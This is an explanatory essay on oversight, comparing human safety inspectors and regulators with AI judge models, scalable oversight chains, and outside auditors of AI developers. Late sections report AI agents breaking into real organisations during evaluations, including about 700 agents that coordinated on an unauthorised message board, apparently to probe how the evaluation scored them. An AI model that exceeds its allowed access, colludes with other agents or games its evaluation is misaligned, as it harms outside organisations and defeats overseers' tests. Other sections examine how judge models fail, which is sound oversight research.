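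Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with safety inspectors in nuclear power, aviation or railways.

### How many reports to check again

Suppose an inspector falsifies one report in ten and has no idea which ones her regulator will back-check. Each randomly chosen report has a 90% chance of being genuine, so the chance that n back-checks all miss the fraud is 0.9ⁿ. To catch her with 95% probability, the regulator needs

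0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

With 28 back-checks, the chance of missing the fraud is 5.2%, and with 29 it is 4.7%, so the regulator needs 29. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is about 3 divided by the share of false reports, so catching an inspector who falsifies one report in a hundred takes about 300 back-checks.

A regulator with a small budget might take years to reach these numbers. If the inspector files 200 reports a year and the regulator back-checks 5% of them, it will check ten a year. If each check has a 10% chance of catching her, the chance of catching her in the first year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and it will take almost three years to reach 95%.

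The calculation also assumes that a back-check always exposes a false report and never casts doubt on an honest one. If it exposes only 70% of false reports, the regulator needs 42 checks. Honest disagreement is a much bigger problem. Suppose two honest inspectors reach different results on 20% of visits. The inspector who falsifies a tenth of her reports will then disagree with the back-checker on

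10% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%

of visits. One mismatch proves nothing, so the regulator has to notice that she has too many. To catch her with 95% probability, while running only a 5% risk of accusing an honest inspector, it needs about 300 back-checks instead of 29.

Peer review and back-checks therefore work well together. If paired visits teach inspectors to read a rope trace the same way, fewer honest inspectors will fail a back-check, and a dishonest one will be easier to identify. Regulators can also focus back-checks on facts that leave little room for judgement, such as whether the inspector visited the site.

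### From kitchens and factories to rare accidents

Researchers can see within months whether food inspectors cite more violations or factories emit less smoke, but severe nuclear accidents are too rare to study this way. A country with 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year, would have one such accident per century on average. An inspection reform that halved the risk would reduce this to one every two centuries, and no experiment could run long enough to detect the difference.

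An experiment in nuclear power would therefore have to measure something more common than meltdowns, such as how many faults inspectors miss. This measure is useful only if missing ordinary faults is related to missing the ones that cause disasters. Feinstein also studied how undetected violations relate to abnormal occurrences, which are closer to what the public fears but still far more common than meltdowns.

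The evidence about disagreement among food inspectors is the part that applies best to nuclear power. Inspectors in both fields have to decide whether a problem is serious enough to record, and GAO found that the NRC's regions differed on this. But a 17% increase in recorded violations would be less clearly beneficial at a reactor than in a kitchen. Plant managers told GAO that extra findings of very low risk could take up limited resources, which might leave less time for more dangerous problems.

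Peer review is also less likely to help with a danger that nobody in the group understands. In King County, lenient inspectors could learn from stricter colleagues who already knew what to cite. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse did not recognise the signs of corrosion, so pairing them would probably have led them to agree with each other and still miss it. A visiting corrosion specialist would have been more useful.

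The Gujarat result's relevance depends on who pays the monitor. It has little relevance to NRC inspectors, who work for the government, and much more to the Boeing employees who approve their employer's designs on the FAA's behalf. A regulator could copy parts of the Gujarat system by paying such people from a central fund, assigning them at random and repeating some of their work. Random assignment would be difficult, however, because few people outside Boeing know its aircraft well enough to replace them.

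A back-check also works only if the evidence is still there. A dirty kitchen may be clean by the next day, which is why King County's inspectors visited together. Inspectors can reach some parts of a reactor only when it is shut down, so the second inspector may have to wait more than a year.

Known-answer tests, which use planted faults, avoid the wait, but the planted faults have to resemble real ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections* describes a 2012 case in which nuclear plant workers had trained to find flaws with ultrasound on a mock-up of a steam generator. The real generator differed from the mock-up, and the workers missed at least five flaws.

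## AI models that check other AI models

American railways have begun to replace some human inspections with machine measurements, under conditions a regulator set in advance. AI developers now use models to check other models, which raises a similar question about when people can safely check less often.

### When a machine may replace a track inspector

Federal rules dating from 1971 require railways to inspect busy main lines twice a week. Inspectors walk the track or ride along it slowly, looking for cracks, worn ties and loose parts. Instrumented cars measure the track's geometry, including the distance between the rails and their alignment. According to FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, railways have used such cars for decades and can now mount the sensors on ordinary freight trains.

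The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), which regulates mainline railways, approved tests in 2018 that combined these measurements with fewer human inspections. But several railways never went below the legal minimum for human inspections, so their results could not show whether fewer inspections would be safe. The agency concluded only that the machines had potential safety benefits. A working group of its advisory committee met 11 times without reaching agreement.

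In April 2025, the railways' trade association asked to cut human inspections from twice a week to twice a month and to take up to 72 hours to deal with most defects the machines found. Larsen and Titus (2025), two Democratic members of the House, urged the government to refuse. A letter from senators, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), supported the technology but warned against relying on it too much. In December, the agency granted a five-year waiver that allows one human inspection a week, on conditions that include these:

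- The railway measures the main track and sidings on the routes concerned at least once a month.
- A qualified person reviews the data, and staff check every reported defect on the ground.
- The railway protects trains from a severe defect immediately and from any other within 24 hours.
- Human inspections return to twice a week if the machines find more than 2 defects per 100 miles, or more than 0.1 severe ones, and stay there until the figures fall.
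- The railway reports every derailment on these routes within a day and sends monthly data, which the agency publishes.

A severe defect is one that requires trains to slow down by two or more speed classes. On a group of routes with 500 miles of track, a single severe defect (0.2 per 100 miles) is enough to suspend the waiver there.

Whether a bend in the rail counts as a defect depends on the speed limit, so a railway could reduce its defect count by lowering the limit just before the measuring run and raising it again afterwards. The Federal Railroad Administration forbids this unless the railway has made repairs. The agency may also run its own measuring cars over the same track and compare the results.

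However, inspections automatically become more frequent again only in response to defects that the machines can measure. If loose bolts became more common without changing the shape of the track, the defect count would stay the same. A government measuring car would miss them too. The remaining weekly inspection is therefore the main protection against such faults.

### What the machines find and miss

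The trade association claims that automated inspection has reduced geometry defects by 90% in some cases, according to FreightWaves. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, an advocacy group, claims in *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* that the machines found more than ten times as many defects as human inspectors in some trials. The track workers' union replies that the machines can detect only 26% of all track defects, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026).

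All three claims come from interested parties, but they could all be true. A machine may be far better than a person at finding the defects it measures and still miss most other kinds. If human inspectors visit half as often and are as likely to spot a defect on each visit as before, those other kinds of defect go unnoticed for twice as long on average.

That last assumption may be too pessimistic, because inspectors with fewer miles to cover might look more carefully. In 2021, a passenger train derailed near Joplin, Montana, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board partly blamed worn rail and other defects, which the railway's inspector had probably missed because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*.

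The freight railway CSX planned to start using the waiver in July 2026 on more than 3,000 miles of route. The waiver took effect for Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, on August 2. Trains have derailed just west of the city four times this year, twice since that date. But Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced human inspections in the region, so neither these derailments nor a safe year there would show whether fewer inspections are enough. The agency will decide after the first year of results whether to allow further cuts.

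### How one model judges another

Developers of large language models need to assess far more answers than people can read, so they often ask a second model, called a judge, whether each answer is correct. They use the verdicts to compare or train models. A judge can also check a model's written reasoning for signs of mistakes or misconduct.

Researchers are also working on scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In one such procedure, debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks a winner. In another, recursive reward modelling, models that have learned to predict human preferences help train more capable models, which then help train the next ones.

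A model that judges another model's answers also needs checking. If people cannot check all the answers, they cannot check all the verdicts either. A third model could check the second, but it may have learned from much of the same text as the other two. The models may therefore miss the same errors, whereas a track geometry car and a human track inspector miss different ones.

### Wrong in the same way

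Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two large collections. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
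|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

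These figures show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both fail on the same question, which the formula for correlated error requires. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and a judge model would itself be wrong on 50 of those questions. The judge approves any answer that matches its own. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50 questions, the judge approves 30 of the errors. If they agreed only by chance among three wrong options, it would approve about 17.

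Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used some models' answers to grade the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were incorrect. A developer who uses last year's model to grade this year's could therefore miss some of the improvement and any mistakes both models make.

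### Judges that prefer their own kind

Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so researchers have to separate similarity from accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, a standard measure of similarity gives

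(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

A value of 0 means the models match no more often than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always match. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to account for the probability a model gives each option.

They then had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how closely it resembled each of nine judges. The judges marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

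Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. The higher scores were partly deserved, because models that resemble a good judge tend to be good themselves. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

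This failure differs from Gawadzinski's leniency toward Southwest Airlines because a judge model can give related models high marks without any loyalty to them, if it shares their errors.

A second experiment suggests that differences between models are useful. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been trained for the task. On average, this raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models gained most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. When the researchers allowed for the gap in accuracy between the two, this relationship became much weaker but did not disappear.

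Such differences may be getting rarer. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across companies. They warn that these correlations do not prove that similarity causes the high scores, and that they could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions. All the models in both studies date from before mid-2025. If the trend has continued, current models will resemble one another even more, but they may also make fewer mistakes.

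### A jury with the answer in hand

A later experiment gave the judges much more help. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), three models analysed computer programs for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then rated each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the program, the model's reasoning, its conclusion and a reference answer.

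For one of the three models, the jury's assessment matched the human one 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across all three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When the researchers demanded stricter evidence, the jury accepted almost no analyses as correct.

In one case, a model generated the claim that a hidden end-of-text marker would make a program reserve too little memory to copy a piece of text. The claim is wrong because the program stops copying at the same marker where it stops counting. All three jurors accepted the claim, but two people working separately rejected it.

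The test was small, with at most 59 analyses per model. The jury did slightly better than the simple rule when it only had to separate correct analyses from the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance. Li and colleagues used jurors from one company, so their experiment cannot show whether a more varied jury would have done better, but it does show that three votes and a reference answer do not guarantee a competent check.

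### Overseeing stronger models in steps

A weak model that cannot reliably oversee a much stronger one might still oversee one that is slightly stronger. That model could then oversee the next, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often such a chain, which they call nested scalable oversight, would succeed.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. If the opponent's rating is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

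1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)).

At a difference of 400 points, this is 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers had models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They then estimated how skill in each role rises with general ability, which they measured using ratings from a public website where people compare chatbots.

In a chain of overseers, every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer and its opponent are evenly matched when they have the same general ability, and the final model is 400 points above the first overseer. Direct oversight then succeeds 9% of the time. With an intermediate model 200 points above the first overseer, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time, which is worse than direct oversight.

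The result changes if the game favours the overseer. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, direct oversight of the stronger model succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a second intermediate model lowers the overall success rate to 56%. Longer chains help only when checking is easier than evading the check, and only up to a point.

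For the four games, Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps and the resulting chance of success against a model 400 points stronger.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one disguised opponent in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
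| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. More capable judges chose the right side more often, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, which is stronger evidence that debate is promising.

These percentages don't predict how often AI oversight will fail. Engels and colleagues told the opponents to deceive, which most models in ordinary use are not told to do, and the games are simpler than real work. But the calculation may be too optimistic about chains, because the researchers played only single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. If the first overseer approves a model with a hidden fault, that model becomes the next overseer, and its fault could help the model after it pass. The researchers acknowledge that such links between steps could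 make errors grow or shrink.

Strulovici's chain of monitors fails because people can profit from lying. This one can fail even if every overseer does its best.

### Judges of different origin

Many remedies for unreliable inspectors work through people's ambitions or fears. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at great speed and scale. A judge model also has no career to protect, so a regulator cannot promote it, fine it or bar it from joining the industry. Some remedies still apply to judge models because they don't work only through ambition or fear.

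The most obvious way to make a judge model more independent is to choose one from a different company, as a regulator might choose an inspector who never worked for the operator. This is easy with software, but it helps only a little. When Kim and colleagues held other features constant in the HuggingFace data, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. Average agreement across all pairs was about 30 points above chance. A developer would do better to measure how similar two models' errors are than to rely on which companies made the models.

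Copies of the same model don't provide independent checks. If one of a regulator's 100 inspectors overlooks corrosion, the other 99 may still notice it elsewhere, but 100 copies of one AI model will tend to overlook it everywhere. However, a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once, which a training course can't do for inspectors.

A different kind of check may be more useful than another model. With the end-of-text marker, someone could have run the program to see whether it reserved enough memory. That would resemble using both geometry cars and track inspectors, but many of the questions people give a judge can't be tested this way.

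### Human back-checks

In a back-check of a judge model, a person assesses a random sample of the same answers. The experiment by Li and colleagues gives some reason to trust the person more than the model. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, two human assessors scored 0.56 with each other, but the jury scored only about 0.15 with either of them. Since 0.56 is only moderate agreement, a single person's verdict may also be wrong.

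As with inspectors' reports, it takes about 300 back-checks to detect an error rate of 1%, whether the judge has given ten thousand verdicts or ten million. Back-checking software therefore takes little work relative to the number of verdicts it can give. Very rare errors remain impractical to detect, since an error rate of one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 checks.

The sample has to include answers that the judge approved. Under the railway waiver, staff must check every defect the machine reports, which exposes false alarms but not missed defects. Many of the missed defects can be found only by the weekly inspection. A developer whose staff review only the cases a judge has flagged would likewise miss bad answers that the judge approved, and would have no weekly inspection to find them.

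Human overseers can also overlook inaccurate outputs, fail to intervene effectively or introduce their own errors, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. One sensible precaution is to have the person assess the answer before seeing the AI judge's verdict, so that the two opinions are formed separately.

Back-checks could also deter the auditors in Gujarat from making false reports. Back-checking a judge model measures its errors but does not deter them, so they will continue until someone retrains or replaces the model.

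### Known-answer tests

Known-answer tests suit software better than most other remedies do. A developer can give an AI judge thousands of answers that contain known errors and count how many it catches, without damaging real equipment, such as a wire rope, to create them. The developer doesn't need to pay the judge a bonus for looking, as Rahman's contract would require for a human monitor. A result for one copy also applies to every identical copy, whereas a test of one human inspector reveals little about her colleagues.

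Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure the error for each pair of judge and model. A single accuracy figure for the judge is not enough, because the judge may score one model too harshly and another too generously. A developer also has to repeat the test after changing either the judge or the model. The same questions can be used for every pair, so most of the human work is in preparing them once.

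A test set loses its value if its answers get into the judge's training data, just as planted faults do if the list of them leaks. A model may also recognise a test from its style and behave differently than in ordinary use. A railway that slows its trains before a measuring run poses a similar problem, but the regulator can ask for its repair records, while it is much harder to establish why a model behaved well. Developers can reduce the risk that a model recognises a test by hiding test cases among real ones and making them resemble real work.

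Even a test that the model does not recognise may not predict how it will behave in a new setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. The first attempt lost money. With improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Because Anthropic changed several things together, it is unclear how much the second agent contributed to the improvement in its offices.

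### Rotation and dissent

The DOT inspector general wanted the FAA to rotate its supervisory inspectors so they would not grow too close to an airline. A judge model that keeps no memory of earlier cases cannot form that kind of relationship. Replacing it with another copy of the same model would change nothing, and replacing it with a different model would help only if the two models make different mistakes.

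Inspectors also rotate because each can be in only one place at a time, whereas a developer who can afford it may run three different AI judges on every case instead of using them in turn. Rotation could still be useful during training. A model trained for months on one judge's scores may learn to produce whatever that judge wrongly approves, and a change of judge might reveal this. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues tested rotation, so this argument is based on their evidence about similarity. However, changing judges would make scores from different months harder to compare.

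When several AI models judge the same answer, the developer can create a simple dissent channel by keeping each verdict and sending cases of disagreement to a person. A majority vote discards the minority's verdict just when it might matter. Goel and colleagues encourage developers to publish models' answers to individual questions as well as their overall scores, which would let outsiders look for such disagreements too.

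Unlike an NRC employee who files a non-concurrence, a judge model does not risk retaliation. But its developer can train it to disagree less, perhaps unintentionally, by treating every departure from the majority as an error. Dissent also requires at least one judge to detect the problem. The jury that accepted the mistaken claim about memory was unanimous, so it would not have referred the claim to a human reviewer.

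### A separate reporting line

Complaints to the FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation bypass the managers they concern, but a judge model's verdicts go wherever people decide to send them. People also decide who writes the judge's instructions and who sets the passing score. If the team that built the model being judged controls all three, it can turn a fail into a pass by rewording a question or lowering the passing score.

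This remedy therefore needs the least adaptation, because it still applies to people. The evidence for it comes from human institutions such as the FAA and Japan's former nuclear regulator, not from experiments with AI models. The track waiver offers a practical pattern, in which railways own the measuring cars and employ the people who review the data, but cannot change the defect limits, and the monthly results become public.

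Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of human oversight. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another watches for patterns over time and can have the system redesigned, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. The second layer matters particularly when an AI model judges other models, because someone who sees only one output at a time may never notice that the judge is consistently lenient toward one family of models.

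They also warn that oversight can create an illusion of control if the people responsible for preventing harm have no means of doing so. A separate reporting line needs to end with someone who has the authority to stop using a model and is willing to do so. Southwest's uninspected planes kept flying even after Foushee's memo about them went straight to the head of the FAA.

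## Outside auditors and evaluators of AI developers

A developer that runs its own judge models can also ignore their results. In 2026, two American states, the White House and some developers therefore made plans to bring in outside auditors and evaluators. An auditor checks whether a developer has followed a set of rules, while an evaluator tests what its models can do and how they behave. The European Union had already given its executive, the European Commission, the power to examine models itself. The table compares four of these arrangements.

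| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who can disqualify the auditor | Who reviews the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | Whatever the two sides agree | A state agency | The agency, mainly after a complaint |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | All materials reasonably needed, under the developer's security rules | Nobody directly, though the state can sue the developer | State officials, from a redacted report |
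| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The model, including its source code | The Commission | EU courts, if the Commission imposes a fine |

### California registers auditors

SB 813, one of two laws California's governor signed on September 9, 2026, sets up a form of state approval for auditors. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating an auditor as an "independent verification organization". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to describe their qualifications and methods. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending designated organisations, for example over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. A developer may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on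 the result. Developers do not have to hire one, and the office of the law's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or conduct audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law (CalMatters, 2026). Auditors must disclose anything within the audit's scope that they could not examine, keep their evidence for ten years, and refuse to audit systems they helped to build. Anyone can report misconduct through the website of the agency that keeps the register. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

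This is fire-alarm oversight, which depends on someone complaining. The developer sees the auditor's work most closely, but it has no reason to report an auditor who missed a problem. The auditor's own employees are a better source of complaints, and the law protects them from retaliation. Under SB 813, designated organisations must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on their methods and funding. Neither law requires the agency to repeat any part of an audit.

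Legislators weakened one safeguard before passing AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job the day after signing a favourable report. In aviation, a former FAA inspector took charge of a compliance programme at Southwest Airlines two weeks after leaving the agency.

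### Illinois requires annual audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require audits of AI developers. The law, SB 315, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no copies.

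The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on its "frontier AI framework". This document explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, but the developer sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. Under a similar arrangement in the ski country, a lift company would decide how many broken wires are too many, then hire an auditor to check that it had counted them. Japan's double check of nuclear licences had a similar weakness.

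Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some full reports anyway, since the Senate's version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) exempted any full reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests. Officials who see only the redacted copy will struggle to judge whether the developer had good reason for the redactions.

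Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $3 million is 0.03% of that revenue.

### The European Commission can choose its own experts

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) relies less on auditors chosen by the developer. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts independent of AI companies to do so. It can require access to the model and its source code.

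The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, a hundred times the maximum in Illinois. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

However, the Commission does not have to evaluate every model at regular intervals. Between evaluations, it depends largely on developers' documents and on warnings from a panel of scientists. EU law is stricter in this respect with the largest online platforms, which must undergo independent audits, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes in its comparison with Illinois.

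### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes much of the accord's wording. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to receive all their reports.

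The chain of monitors therefore begins and ends inside the company. Independent directors may be stricter than the executives, but the accord gives nobody else the power to act if they don't. None of the four promises covers publishing the auditors' findings.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on December 3 to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year. They have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, and their board committees aim to meet by then. Some auditors may therefore start work before they have standards to audit against. The auditors could help write the standards, but they would then be checking controls they had helped design, which California's law will forbid.

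The accord may be temporary, since its signatories accept that it might make sense to turn its steps into law. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force announced on October 4 has 120 days, until about February 1, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed outside evaluators in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. These evaluators would most closely resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who see everyday work that an annual visitor would miss. But resident inspectors work for the government, whereas a developer can end an arrangement it entered voluntarily. An embedded evaluator's independence will depend on who pays, how long the contract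 lasts, and whether the evaluator may publish criticism without permission. Even an independent evaluator on site can miss serious problems, as the NRC's resident inspectors did at Davis-Besse.

### Tests that broke into real organisations

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

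In a test of this kind, evaluators ask a model to attack practice targets so they can learn what it might do to real ones. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach anything else. These evaluations were meant to reveal a danger in the models but exposed outsiders to it. Planting faults to test human inspectors carries a similar risk.

The evaluators needed to check the test environment as well as the model. They could, for example, first run a harmless program in the environment that tries to contact a server they own. If the server receives a message, the environment is not sealed. This known-answer test of the environment's isolation takes very little effort, but it detects only the routes that the program tries.

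Anthropic responded by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This was a reasonable precaution, but it also suspended a check on the models. Among the American laws, SB 813 comes closest to addressing the problem, because it requires California to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend a designated organisation. This requirement would not cover tests that developers run themselves.

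### Who investigated the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other people. It disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report.

On August 26, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their accounts. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

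An accident board normally has a public budget and a legal right to evidence. METR, a private organisation, had no such right to OpenAI's records and needed the company's cooperation. Its investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR also used a model from the same family as the attackers.

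METR's findings embarrassed OpenAI, and the free credits are not evidence that METR softened them. But an organisation that will need the same company's help with its next investigation has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Spain's investigation of the Santiago derailment showed that accident boards are not always more independent.

METR had good reason to use a model, since one person reading 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would need about 146 eight-hour days. But as with other AI judges, a model from the same family as the attackers may share their errors, so people should also read a random sample of the messages.

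METR's report came out 44 days after the attack ended, while Greece's accident board took two years to report on the Tempi collision. Speed is valuable when developers may release a new model before a longer investigation ends. But nobody had a duty to review METR's conclusions. Readers can compare the three reports, but if all three relied on records that OpenAI selected, they could have the same gaps.

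### Who would accredit the auditors

Some of the strongest calls for supervision come from auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. Her article in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) has a headline describing a "giant loophole" in the accord and, beneath it, the question of who audits the AI auditors. Another commercial auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that rules would keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

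If a thorough audit cost $3 million and a superficial one cost $500,000, a developer would have little financial reason to choose the thorough one, provided both reports satisfied the law and looked much the same after redaction. Accreditation could exclude firms that do superficial audits, but it could also exclude cheaper competitors that do good work, so established firms' support for it is partly self-interested.

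A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large AI developers, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

California considered stronger versions of SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft would have let the attorney general appoint private bodies to certify models. If someone sued over harm done by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. A later draft would have created a state commission to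 set minimum and advanced standards for audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law contains neither plan. Under it, an audit can count as evidence in court but does not settle the case.

Whoever oversees the auditors will have few audits to examine. Suppose Illinois requires audits of ten companies each year, and auditors skip steps in one audit out of ten. As with back-checks of an inspector's reports, the state would need to repeat about 29 audits to be 95% sure of finding one with skipped steps, which is almost every audit for three years. The state would do better to repeat small parts of each audit, for example by rerunning a few safety tests or comparing some incident records with the auditor's notes.

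### Objections to the audits

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, so a register would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, argued that businesses depend on audited accounts and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI.

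Bennett's point is stronger than the analogy, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply. California has since postponed its register from 2027 to 2029 and told the agency to identify standards in the meantime. Illinois will start its audits a year before California's register opens. One way to judge auditors before standards are agreed is to give each applicant a model with a hidden fault and see whether they find it.

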